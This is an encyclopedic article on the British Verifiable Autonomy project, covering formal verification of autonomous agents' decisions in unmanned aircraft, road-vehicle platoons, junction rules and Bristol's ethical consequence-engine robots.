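# The Verifiable Autonomy project and the formal verification of autonomous systems' decisions

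## The project and its method of verifying decisions

Verifiable Autonomy was a British research project on how to prove in advance what an autonomous system will decide. An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them without direct human control, such as an unmanned aircraft that picks its own landing site or a robot that chooses its own way through a collapsed building. Engineers already had good methods for showing that such a machine flies level or keeps its distance from a wall, but far fewer good methods for checking the choices that a pilot, driver or operator used to make. The project put those choices into a separate, readable program and applied formal verification to it. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated property.

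### The consortium, its money and its dates

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funded the project. RoboticsTomorrow's *Bristol Robotics Laboratory to Research, Develop and Demonstrate Verifiably 'Ethical' Robots* (2014) put the total at £1.4 million, shared by three universities. Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at Liverpool, led the project. Sandor Veres led the Sheffield part from the department of automatic control and systems engineering, and Alan Winfield led the University of the West of England (UWE) part at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The project site at the University of Liverpool lists five other researchers: Louise Dennis and Maryam Kamali at Liverpool, Owen McAree at Sheffield, and Wenguo Liu and Dieter Vanderelst in Bristol. Liverpool handled the verification and Sheffield the control engineering. Bristol's role, according to UWE Bristol's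 *Verifiable Autonomy*, was to build robots that can behave ethically. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) credit EPSRC grants EP/L024845/1 and EP/L024861/1, the Liverpool and UWE shares of the award.

The grant ran from September 2014 to March 2019, according to the list on the University of Liverpool's *Michael Fisher* page. Fisher's older list of projects, also at the University of Liverpool, gives 2018 as the end date. The older list probably shows planned dates, because it also gives 2018 for the end of a related research network that ran to May 2019 according to the grant list. The whole team first met in Sheffield on 5 December 2014. The project blog at the University of Liverpool (2014) mentions discussions of open science, ethical robots, convoys of vehicles and how to turn sensor data into something a program can reason about.

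The team set itself five objectives:

1. Find workable routes to verification beyond the agent model checking that it had already developed.
2. Extend the properties it could verify to cover at least probability and real time, as well as beliefs and goals.
3. Work out which ethical and legal requirements people actually want to verify, and adapt the method to them.
4. Develop reliable ways for a machine to learn skills, plans and perhaps goals, with verification that can cope with the learning.
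5. Build demonstrators and use them to judge whether the approach was practical.

### Why the decisions sit in a separate program

A drone mostly makes continuous adjustments, such as holding its height or correcting for gusts, but it occasionally has to make a discrete choice, such as whether to divert. Engineers traditionally described both together in a hybrid automaton, a set of states joined by transitions, in which each state has equations for quantities like speed and position. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) explain that this works badly for complicated choices because one step of logical reasoning may become a string of states. The checking tools scale poorly as the number of discrete states grows, and they often have to treat the whole system as a single unit, which limits how much of an earlier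 result engineers can reuse after a change.

The Liverpool design separates decision-making from control. Fisher (2019), in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, compares this to the division of work between a pilot and an autopilot. An autopilot can hold a path, keep the aircraft steady and plan a route around an obstacle. The human pilot decides where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. In an autonomous aircraft, a program makes the pilot's decisions, and conventional feedback controllers do the autopilot's work. The separation allows each part to be checked by methods that suit it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, propose formal verification for the decision-maker, mathematical analysis and simulation for the controllers, and real-world testing for the hardware.

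The method depends on being able to read the reasons for a system's decisions. A neural network can act autonomously, but its reasons are hard to read, so the group uses a rational agent, a program that chooses actions using explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. It is also called a BDI agent, for belief, desire and intention. In this context, a belief is information that the program currently holds, which may be false. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal that the program is actively pursuing.

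The Liverpool group writes most of its agents in the language Gwendolen. The programmer supplies initial beliefs and a set of plans, each with a trigger, a guard and a body. In a toy example from Fisher, Dennis and Webster, the trigger is the goal of eating, and the guard requires the agent to believe that it has money and no food. The body sends the agent to the shop to buy food and then home to eat, and adds the belief that it has eaten. In each cycle, a Gwendolen agent turns new perceptions into beliefs, processes messages, selects an intention and a plan, and carries out the next step.

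### From sensor readings to a checked property

The abstraction engine, a component between the controllers and the agent, converts streams of sensor readings into beliefs that the agent either holds or does not. For example, the controllers may store a vehicle's position as exact coordinates, but the agent may need only the fact of whether the vehicle is within reasonable bounds of where it should be. When a reading crosses a threshold, the agent gains or loses a belief. This makes exhaustive checking possible by reducing infinitely many possible readings to a short list of beliefs.

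In the lecture slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes a robot with two rules. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows a path if it believes there is one. Each belief is either present or absent, so there are only four cases to work through.

| Believes "obstacle" | Believes "path" | Rules that apply | Does the agent intend to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | neither | no, and it need not |
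| yes | no | stop | yes |
| no | yes | follow | no, and it need not |
| yes | yes | both | only if "stop" takes priority |

The requirement is that an agent that believes there is an obstacle will try to stop. In logical notation:

□ (B obstacle → I stop)

The box means "always", so what follows it must hold at every moment of every possible run of the program. B means "the agent believes", and "B obstacle" is true whenever the agent's current beliefs contain "obstacle" or logically imply it. The formula does not depend on whether there is a real obstacle in the road. I means "the agent intends", which is true here when stopping is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for it. The arrow is an ordinary "if … then", so the property holds automatically whenever the agent does not believe there is an obstacle.

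In the remaining case, the robot holds both beliefs, so both rules apply, and their wording does not determine which one the program selects. If it selects "follow", the property is false, and a model checker will return that run as a counterexample. The programmer can then add a guard to the second rule so that the robot follows a path only when it does not believe there is an obstacle.

A problem in two rules is easy to spot, but programmers can miss interactions in a larger set of plans. Fisher, Dennis and Webster found such an interaction when they tried and failed to prove that an agent steering a satellite would, under suitable conditions, always return it to its path. If a request to move elsewhere arrived during a correction, the agent's goals and plans could combine so that the satellite tried to go to two places at once.

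Real agents also need time to turn a belief into a plan, so a property may need the further operator ◇, "eventually". For the satellite, the researchers proved that if the agent believes it has left its path, it will eventually intend to return:

□ (B ¬on_path → ◇ I on_path)

To cover all the cases, the researchers connect the agent to an artificial environment that supplies its perceptions at random, and the checker explores both outcomes of each random choice. With *n* independent beliefs there are 2ⁿ combinations at every step (four for two beliefs, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for twenty), so the computation needed to check them all grows very quickly.

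Some of these combinations could never occur in reality. Including them is safe, because a property that holds for every combination also holds for the ones that do occur. But a failure is harder to interpret, because the counterexample may depend on an impossible input. In that case, the researchers state an explicit hypothesis about the environment and prove the property under it. Dennis and colleagues consider this an advantage over building a detailed model of the world, where such assumptions are so deeply embedded that even the modellers may not notice them.

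### Gwendolen, AJPF and the checking of real programs

Model checking is a type of formal verification that automatically explores every state a system or model can reach. A tutorial by Fisher and Dennis, in *Verifiable Autonomy*, introduces it with a program that picks a number *x* from one to four and then moves it one step at a time towards two. The requirement is that *x* eventually equals two, so a model checker searches for a run in which *x* never equals two. The program has four possible runs: 1–2, 2, 3–2 and 4–3–2. All of them reach two, which proves the requirement.

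Traditional model checkers explore a model of the program, which someone has to write by hand or extract from the code. A proof about the model applies to the program only as far as the two match, so it may miss errors in the code. Java Pathfinder (JPF), an open-source checker for Java programs, avoids this problem by running the program itself. Java programs normally run on a "virtual machine", software that executes their instructions. JPF uses a modified virtual machine that records every choice, backs up and tries the alternatives, while a monitor checks for forbidden sequences of events.

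JPF has no operators for beliefs or goals. The researchers supplied them through the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a Java toolkit for building interpreters for agent languages, with shared data structures for beliefs, goals and intentions. Gwendolen is one of the languages built with it. Agent Java Pathfinder (AJPF) extends JPF so that a property can refer to those structures, including an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and last action, and what is perceptible in its environment. The whole package, which both runs and verifies agents, is called MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages).

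Verification is slow because a Gwendolen program runs on an AIL interpreter, which runs on JPF's virtual machine, which runs on an ordinary Java virtual machine. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) describe AJPF as at least ten times slower than JPF, which is itself slow. Fisher and Dennis describe checks that take minutes or hours, whereas checkers that work on models take seconds. Kamali and colleagues accepted the slower speed in their study of road convoys because, in their view, certification requires checking the actual agent program in each vehicle. They verified the same code that controlled the vehicles in their simulator.

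Nearly all of these tools and methods existed before the grant. EPSRC had funded a Liverpool project on model checking agent programming languages from 2006 to 2009. The group published papers on Gwendolen and the AIL in 2008 and a full account of AJPF in 2012, and both of the 2013 papers that set out the method predate Verifiable Autonomy. The new project should therefore be judged on what it did with the tools. The Autonomy and Verification Network, the research group around Fisher and Dennis, says its part was to extend the existing techniques, especially to legal and ethical requirements. Dennis reports in the later slides that MCAPL was still actively maintained after the funding ended, with a release every year.

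### Right choices and good outcomes

Verification of a safety-critical system conventionally aims to show that nothing bad can ever happen, or □ ¬bad. Dennis and colleagues replace that with □ B ¬bad: the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. The extra letter changes the subject of the proof. A proof of □ ¬bad is a claim about the world, and it is only as good as the model of the world behind it. A proof of □ B ¬bad concerns the contents of a program, which someone can inspect completely. The same idea governs the choice of goals. If the agent believes that achieving some goal φ would eventually lead to something bad, it must not intend φ:

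B (φ → ◇ bad) → ¬ I φ

The method's central claim is that one can prove that an agent acts for the right reasons, meaning that it never selects an option it believes to be dangerous, but not that events will then turn out well. Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend this limited aim partly on the practical grounds that no model of the real world is exact. They also argue that we judge people in the same way, regarding their conduct as safe if they took account of the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could see, even if something they could not have known about then went wrong. Aircraft certification already relies on this attitude, since certifiers usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. With a rational agent, engineers can check whether that assumption holds.

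The same article describes a robot that searches rubble for survivors. The researchers proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it either believes it has found a human or believes the area is empty. It may still be wrong, because its sensors can miss someone buried deep. If the researchers also assume that the sensors detect any human who is there and that the motors do what the agent commands, it follows by ordinary logic that the robot will find the human or that the area really is empty. When a second robot helps lift the rubble, the researchers check each agent separately and combine the results, assuming also that messages between the two get through. The model checker doesn't establish any of these assumptions, which need testing or the mathematics of control theory.

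The translation from readings to beliefs should be trusted no more than the sensors and motors. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold for "obstacle" badly, so that the belief appears only when the robot is already touching the wall. The proof about the four cases remains valid, but the robot still hits the wall. No property stated in terms of "B obstacle" can expose the error, because the error lies in how the readings are translated into that belief. Kamali and colleagues acknowledge that they are sure of the agent's decisions as long as their abstractions of the environment are correct.

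Fisher puts the claim in terms of trust, which he divides into reliability (whether the robot works predictably) and "beneficiality" (whether it is trying to help us). He expects formal verification to add confidence in both, but especially in beneficiality. That expectation is reasonable when a programmer has written down the agent's goals and plans, as in Gwendolen, but much less secure when the agent acquires new plans as it runs. In 2013, Fisher, Dennis and Webster listed planning and learning among the matters they had not yet considered in any detail.

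## Decisions of unmanned aircraft and road vehicles

Pilots normally obey the Rules of the Air, which require, for example, an aircraft to turn right when it meets another head-on. But people expect a pilot to break those rules if obeying them would cost lives. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues tried to give an unmanned aircraft the same flexibility in a form they could verify. Their prototype agent language, Ethan, extends Gwendolen. Ethan predates the Verifiable Autonomy grant, and in the paper they credit three other EPSRC projects and the Virtual Engineering Centre. The journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), appeared while the grant was running.

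### An aircraft that breaks rules as a last resort

In ordinary flight, an Ethan agent uses plans that programmers wrote in advance. The researchers assume that these plans are ethical and have already been verified against the Rules of the Air. The agent records which plans it has tried for its current goal and does not repeat them. If it runs out of plans, it sends an external planner the goal and a list of the ethical concerns that apply in the current situation. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it may violate.

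The agent then chooses between plans using an ethical policy, in which people have ranked how bad it is to violate each concern. Dennis and colleagues contrast this with an "ethical governor" that other researchers had proposed for military drones, which forbids any plan it judges unethical. Such a governor is little help when every available plan does some harm. Ethan allows the agent to choose a harmful plan, but only if it has nothing better.

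The researchers start from four general concerns, listed here from least to most serious: damage to property, damage to the aircraft itself, harm to animals and harm to people. What counts as a violation depends on the situation. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground, but may be harmless in the air. Each phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing, therefore has its own list of specific outcomes to avoid, ranked by number, with higher numbers for worse violations.

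To compare two plans, the agent starts at the most serious rank and counts how many concerns each plan would violate there. If the counts are equal, it moves down a rank. At the first rank where the counts differ, the plan with the higher count is worse. If the counts never differ, the plans are equally ethical.

One of the test scenarios involves an aircraft that is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three places to land:

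| Concern (rank) | Field with power lines | Field with people | Empty public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting people (5) | no | yes | no |
| Damaging critical infrastructure (4) | yes | no | yes |
| Hitting objects on the ground (3) | yes | no | no |
| Breaking the 500-foot low-flying rule (2) | yes | yes | yes |
| Damaging the aircraft (1) | yes | no | no |

Rank 5 rules out the field with people. The other two sites tie at rank 4, and rank 3 rules out the field with power lines, so the aircraft lands on the road.

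Under this rule, minor violations never add up to a major one. Landing among the power lines violates four concerns and landing among people only two, but the power lines are still the better choice. The rule also doesn't account for degree or probability. Hitting one person counts the same as hitting a crowd, and because the planner labels a plan with any concern the plan risks violating, a remote chance of hitting someone counts as much as a near certainty.

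### What the aircraft proofs covered

The researchers developed their scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. They ran their proof on a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three options. A left turn breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2), a return to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4), and an emergency landing risks that collision and also violates concerns of ranks 3 and 2. The agent tries the left turn first. When the intruder matches that turn as well, the agent returns to base.

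For the proof, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so the model checker explored every combination of plans succeeding and failing. Dennis and colleagues proved four properties of this form, one for each concern φ:

□ (B concern(φ) → B others_violate(L))

Here L is a list of concerns at least as serious as φ. The formula means that whenever the agent selects a plan that violates φ, every plan it has not yet tried violates something on the list. Each proof explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

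These four properties are weaker than the full ordering rule. Once the left turn has failed, an agent that chose the emergency landing over the return to base would still satisfy all four, because both plans risk a collision with an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues write that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option. They call the work preliminary and leave open how well it would scale. They also had to give the agent extra beliefs used only in the proof, which they consider undesirable because they could affect how the program runs.

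The 2016 paper states more carefully that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". In her slides, Dennis lists three ways the group explored the aircraft's choices. In one, as in the prototype, they kept the set of plans fixed and varied whether the plans succeeded. In another, they varied which plans were available and checked that the aircraft landed on a road only if there was no field to land in. In the most general, they used anonymous plans with every possible combination of violated concerns. The journal version probably added the last two. The anonymous plans matter most because a result about them does not depend on the options written for one particular emergency.

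Even the general result takes the ranking as given. Dennis and colleagues accept this, and describe the agent as autonomous in its choice of actions but not in its choice of ethical policy. The agent's decisions therefore depend heavily on the judgement of whoever writes the rankings, and the paper's own rankings differ between cases. The general list ranks damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, but in a scenario where the brakes fail on the runway, hitting the runway lights ranks as worse than damaging the aircraft. One code listing in the paper also prints the ranks for that scenario in reverse order. This is probably a slip, because the paper reports that the agent turns left, towards the lights. An agent using the printed ranks would continue straight towards a manned aircraft, and a proof that it obeyed its ranking would still succeed.

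Dennis's slides suggest that, in theory, the people affected could approve the ranking as a fair statement of their values. Dennis and Fisher (2024) later argued in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that collecting people's values is not enough to guarantee that such a system is correct, partly because some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution.

Another limitation was that the researchers wrote a stand-in planner for each scenario rather than a general one. Each stand-in returned prepared options with the labels already attached. The researchers reply that planning was not their subject and that existing route planners could do the job. That is fair for the routes but less so for the labels, because a real planner would have to detect that a particular field has people in it. If it missed them, the agent would choose the field on the basis of a wrong label.

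The agent also had to be in exactly one situation at a time, and its designers had to know every situation in advance. So although the title refers to "unforeseen circumstances", Ethan could cope with failed plans only in kinds of situation that its designers had foreseen. Dennis and colleagues noted that if two situations overlap, and one ranks concern *a* while the other ranks concern *b*, the agent may be unable to compare *a* with *b*. For an unknown situation, they proposed a local agent that would tell the aircraft which outcomes count as harm there. They left both problems to future work, and the group later returned to the problem of changing contexts.

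### How a vehicle joins and leaves a platoon

Verifiable Autonomy's main road study had to deal with both cooperation and time, whereas the aircraft agent made its decisions alone and its proofs involved no deadlines. The Liverpool and Sheffield grants paid for Kamali and colleagues to study platoons, in which a professional driver leads a line of vehicles that follow under automatic control. Each follower keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front and exchanges messages with the others. An agent in the lead vehicle coordinates the platoon, and an agent in each follower decides when to make requests and when to act.

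A vehicle that wants to join in the middle, in front of vehicle X, goes through the following steps. The distances come from the 2016 preprint by Kamali and colleagues:

1. The vehicle asks the leader for the place.
2. If the platoon has room for another vehicle, the leader tells X to drop back until there is a gap of about 17 metres.
3. When X reports that the gap is ready, the leader agrees to the request, and the human driver of the joining vehicle changes lane.
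4. The automatic controller takes over the speed and closes in on the vehicle ahead. At less than 20 metres, it takes over the steering as well.
5. The new member reports to the leader, which tells X to close up to about 5 metres.

To leave a platoon, a vehicle requests permission, widens the gap in front of it to the maximum, and returns control of speed and steering to its driver, who changes lane.

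The platoon leader handles only one request to join or leave at a time. Suppose one vehicle were widening its gap to leave while the vehicle behind it dropped back to let another join. If the departing vehicle left before the joining vehicle arrived, the two parts of the platoon could end up too far apart, and closing the distance could cause a collision with the joining vehicle.

### Verifying decisions and timing separately

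A platoon is safe only if its agents make the right decisions and its manoeuvres finish in time. AJPF can check the agents' decisions, but it does not model real time and is too slow to verify a whole platoon. Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, can check the platoon's timing but does not run Gwendolen code or reason about beliefs.

Kamali and colleagues could divide the work because each of their requirements concerned either what an agent believes and does or how long a manoeuvre takes. None required an agent to form a belief within five seconds, for example. They used two sets of simplified components. In the formulas below, A is an agent, V is a vehicle with its surroundings, and Comms is the communication between vehicles. A prime marks a simplified version, ∥ means "running together with", and ⊨ means "satisfies".

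For each vehicle: V′ ∥ A ∥ Comms′ ⊨ φ(agent)

For the platoon: V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ Comms ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φ(time)

The first check uses the agent's real code and removes the clocks from everything around it. Without clocks, events can happen in every order that was possible before and in some new ones, so a property that holds in the untimed model must also hold in the timed one. The second check keeps the clocks but reduces each agent to its inputs and outputs. This doesn't change the timing, because the researchers treat the agent's own reasoning as instantaneous. If both checks succeed, the complete system satisfies both kinds of requirement.

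Among the agent properties was the rule that a vehicle must not move over without permission:

□ (G join → (¬D change_lane W B agreement))

G means that the agent has the goal, D means that it performs the action, and W means "unless". While the vehicle wants to join, it does not start to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed. Kamali and colleagues also proved that an agent does not switch on automatic speed control if it never believes it has changed lane, or automatic steering if it never believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead. Other properties required that something eventually happens, for example that a vehicle with permission starts to change lane.

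The Liverpool method normally uses completely random inputs, but that would have produced too many combinations for these checks. The researchers instead supplied only the inputs that a working vehicle and communication system could plausibly produce, so the proofs do not cover completely unanticipated input. Even with this restriction, the preprint reports that the agent checks took around 12 hours. The final article gives around 20 minutes, although its conclusion still mentions 12 hours for some properties.

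The Uppaal model had a leader and three followers. Its durations came from engineering analysis, with 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change and 5 to 15 seconds each for adjusting a gap and for closing in. Uppaal verified in under three seconds that a vehicle never receives permission to join before the gap is ready. It also verified that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds and leaving takes between 30 and 50.

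The translation between the two tools was the weakest part of the proof. AJPF produced a map of the agent's behaviour with 1,396 states. An algorithm removed the internal beliefs and merged equivalent states, which left 34. The researchers then adapted the result by hand into a Uppaal model with 29 locations. The combined proof requires this model to match the outward behaviour of the real code, and a mistake in the manual step could break the match without either tool detecting it. Kamali and colleagues named full automation as the next step.

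### Simulation, rovers and a missing plan

The team tested the platoon in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, with conventional controllers in MATLAB handling speed and steering. It later tested the platoon on small outdoor rovers. It posted demonstrations of the simulation in May 2016 and of the hardware in January 2017.

Simulation exposed an error that verification had missed. In the first version of the artificial environment, every attempt to change lane succeeded, so the model checker did not detect that the agent had no plans for a failed lane change. After the simulation, Kamali and colleagues corrected the environment and then the agent.

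The final version still assumed reliable communication. If messages arrive late, a platoon should either hold a safe formation or break up. The verified code included neither procedure, because adding them made the agent too complicated for AJPF to verify any property. The proofs therefore cover a human driver failing to change lane, but not the loss of a radio link during a manoeuvre.

### Adding space to the platoon

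The platoon proofs also assumed that a vehicle changing lanes would not hit anything. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, replaced this assumption with a controller that reasons about space. The Verifiable Autonomy grant and two others funded the work.

The controller treats the road as regions that vehicles can claim or reserve. A vehicle's reservation covers its own length and the distance it needs to stop. A claim works like a turn signal, and marks a space in the next lane that the vehicle would like to use. If the claim overlaps another vehicle's claim or reservation, the controller waits for a limited time and then abandons the manoeuvre. Otherwise it turns the claim into a reservation, and the vehicle holds space in both lanes until it has moved across. Safety means that no two reservations ever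 overlap:

□ ¬∃c (c ≠ e ∧ ⟨re(e) ∧ re(c)⟩)

In words, vehicle *e*'s reservation never overlaps the reservation of any other vehicle *c*. The angle brackets mean "somewhere on the road".

Linker had already used Isabelle/HOL, software that checks mathematical proofs step by step, to prove this for a more general controller. The researchers showed that the platoon's controller allows only behaviour covered by that proof. They then used Uppaal to check that the enlarged system, with a leader and four other vehicles, could not get stuck, that vehicles could still join and leave, and that the earlier time limits still held.

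The researchers did not run AJPF again, and avoiding that step was the main practical benefit of working in modules. They justify this by saying that the agent's part of the system had not changed, though elsewhere they describe the agent program as having "only minor changes". Because the method's main advantage is that it checks the actual code, even a minor edit would ordinarily require a new check. The safety result also assumes that every vehicle keeps its distance and follows the same procedure for changing lanes around the platoon, which is not the case when a human driver cuts in.

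### Highway Code rules for road junctions

A vehicle outside a platoon has no leader to grant permission and has to rely on the rules of the road. Alves, Dennis and Fisher's *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle* starts from the observation that designers of autonomous vehicles deal with obstacles, routes and speed but rarely represent the traffic rules explicitly. Gleifer Vaz Alves, of the Federal University of Technology – Paraná in Brazil, worked on this with Dennis and Fisher of Liverpool, who, with their tools, connect the work to Verifiable Autonomy. The first paper, Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2018), *Formalisation of the Rules of the Road*, comes from a workshop held during the grant, and the fullest account appeared after the grant had ended.

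In *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle* (2021), Alves, Dennis and Fisher encoded three of the 14 junction rules in the UK Highway Code. Under rule 170, drivers should watch for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and wait for a safe gap. Under rule 171, they must stop at a stop sign, and under rule 172, they must give way to traffic on the main road at a give-way sign. The researchers wrote each rule in temporal logic, built a timed model of the junction in Uppaal, and programmed the vehicle's agent in Gwendolen.

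They verified 30 properties. The 18 in Uppaal took at most a hundredth of a second each, and included the requirement that the car never enters the junction while another road user is crossing. The 12 in AJPF took between six and ten seconds each. One of them was:

□ (D enter → (B safe_gap ∧ B no_road_user))

The car enters only if it believes there is a safe gap and nobody in the way. The original also allows for a gap that opens while the car waits. The agent adopts a different goal for each kind of sign, so the record of a run shows which rule the agent applied. Alves and colleagues suggest that investigators could use this record after an accident to decide whether the agent or the wording of the rule needs to change.

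The Highway Code does not define a "safe gap" precisely enough for a machine, and the proofs do not supply a more precise definition. In the tests, a random choice determined whether a gap existed, and the environment passed the result to the agent. The researchers also chose the time limits in the Uppaal model, such as how long a car checks the road before it moves, because the Code does not specify them. They see some value in this because it shows which assumptions a digital version of the Code would have to state.

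The junction was a grid of nine squares with one autonomous car, and the model left out speed, steering and collision avoidance. It also simplified rule 172. A driver at a give-way sign may continue without stopping if the road is clear, but the agent records that it has stopped as well as given way. The properties therefore show that the agent applies the researchers' cautious version of the rule.

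Collenette, Dennis and Fisher later moved the rules into a separate agent that advises the car (*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, 2022). The agent recommends actions and marks whether the rules make each one compulsory, and the car reasons about whether to obey.

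## Winfield's ethical robots and the proofs about them

The unmanned aircraft chose between plans that a stand-in planner had already labelled with the harm they might do. In Bristol, Alan Winfield's group built robots that predict the harm themselves, by simulating each action before taking it. Winfield had once written that robots cannot be ethical. In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he credits Michael Fisher with changing his mind by repeatedly arguing that the idea of ethical robots deserved serious thought. The two groups then tried to prove that such a robot follows its rules.

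### The consequence engine

A consequence engine is a robot component that simulates the outcome of each available action and filters the actions by how much harm they would do. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes one that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. In the paper's example, a robot and a human are heading for a hole in the ground. The engine simulates four actions and scores the result for each party as 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision or 10 for falling into the hole.

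| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |

If the human's score is the same for every action, the robot does whatever is safe for itself. If the scores differ, it takes the action with the lowest score for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, into the human's path, although standing still would be safer for the robot. But if the human were going to fall whatever the robot did, the robot would avoid the hole.

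Winfield and colleagues compare this rule to the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. They do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical. In a reply in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, a philosopher grants that the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of its actions, but says this doesn't mean it can choose the right action all things considered.

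### Trials with one and two "humans"

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. The "hole" was a virtual square, 60 centimetres across, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. A second e-puck played the human. It could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole, so the ethical robot could save it by getting in its way and making it turn aside. The work predates Verifiable Autonomy, and the only funding the paper acknowledges is a German exchange grant.

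The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so every half second it could simulate about 30 actions, each ten seconds ahead. The actions were moves to points on a grid around the hole and the robot's goal. To score so many actions, the researchers replaced the simple table with a sum of two "pulls", one towards the goal and a stronger one towards any robot in danger.

With one "human", the ethical robot succeeded in every run. The researchers then added a second "human" at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, the robot saved at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that the robot saved exactly one in 16 runs, both in three and neither in 14.

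The robot had enough time to save one "human" even in the runs where it saved neither. It failed because it "dithered": it set off towards one, recalculated half a second later, and turned towards the other. When it succeeded, this was often because small differences in starting position or timing had put one "human" in danger slightly earlier.

The researchers left out a rule for breaking ties because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide it. That is a good reason not to program a preference for one person over another, but it does not justify the dithering, since the robot could have picked one person at random and stuck to that choice. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that the robots in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* do this.

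The engine also assumed that the "human" would continue in a straight line at the same speed, which was only roughly true. Recalculating often compensated for this, because the error shrank as the robots got closer. An overhead camera system supplied the position of every robot, and the researchers told the robot where the hole was. The trials therefore tested prediction and choice, but not whether a robot could recognise a person or a hazard.

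### A grid version for the model checker

Dennis and colleagues wanted a result that covered every possible run. They used the model checker AJPF, which requires a Java program with a finite number of states. The e-puck program was in Python and its robots moved through continuous space, so the researchers rewrote the engine as a prototype, which took less than a week. The new version returned to the simple scores in the table. It kept only the actions that were best for the humans, then the best of those for the robot.

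The new world was a 5×5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square in a straight line, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The researchers used AJPF to prove that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human, and the robot could not reach the human without falling in itself. They instead proved the narrower property that if a human is in danger and the robot has a safe path to that human, the robot never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

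They had not necessarily expected this to hold for both humans, since the robot might have had to choose between them, but it never had to. Its first move was always to the same far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. Whenever both humans moved at once, the hole then blocked its way to the second human. The proof therefore does not show how the engine would handle a real dilemma.

The researchers also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. PRISM calculated that the first human never falls into the hole and the second falls with a probability of 0.71875. So on the grid, at least one human always stays out of the hole, and both do in about 28% of runs. With the e-pucks, at least one stayed out in 58% of runs and both did in 9%.

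The figures differ because the two systems had little in common beyond the basic rule. A robot on the grid can cross the arena in one step. The humans on the grid move by coin toss, whereas the e-pucks drove steadily towards the hole and differed only slightly in timing and direction. The grid robot's fixed move to the corner also determines which human it can reach. The probability is exact for the grid but does not predict how the physical robots would behave.

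Checking the engine on its own was more informative. Dennis and colleagues removed the grid and gave the engine four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision and robot in a collision. AJPF explored all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations. They proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put the human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same. They also proved that it selects an action predicted to put the robot in the hole only if every other action is predicted to put the robot or the human in the hole or involve the human in a collision.

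This result holds for any surroundings, but it takes the predictions as given. The engine judges one action at a time, so it cannot detect that a harmless move will leave only harmful ones. It also cannot make exceptions to its priorities, for example by letting a robot avoid destruction by coming slightly too close to a person.

### A robot designed for verification

The grid proof covered a rewritten program, not the one the physical robots ran. To narrow this gap, the Liverpool and Bristol groups designed a new system together, funded by the Verifiable Autonomy grants. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) presents the results. It builds on *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), which had moved the experiments to NAO robots, humanoids about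 60 centimetres tall.

The 2017 robot combined all the predicted outcomes of an action into one desirability score. Bremner and colleagues replaced the score with explicit rules, because people find a single number hard to interpret and because arbitrary numbers give a model checker too many states to explore. The new system has four modules, which work together as follows:

1. The robot's controller proposes tasks, such as walking to a certain object. The simulation module predicts where each task would leave the robot and the human.
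2. The decision module checks whether every proposed task would let the human get too close to danger. If so, it calls the planner module.
3. The planner suggests three points where the robot could intercept the human, and the simulation module tests those too.
4. The decision module compares all the tasks and selects one.

The recording module, an "ethical black box", logs the positions, predictions, beliefs and comparisons behind each decision.

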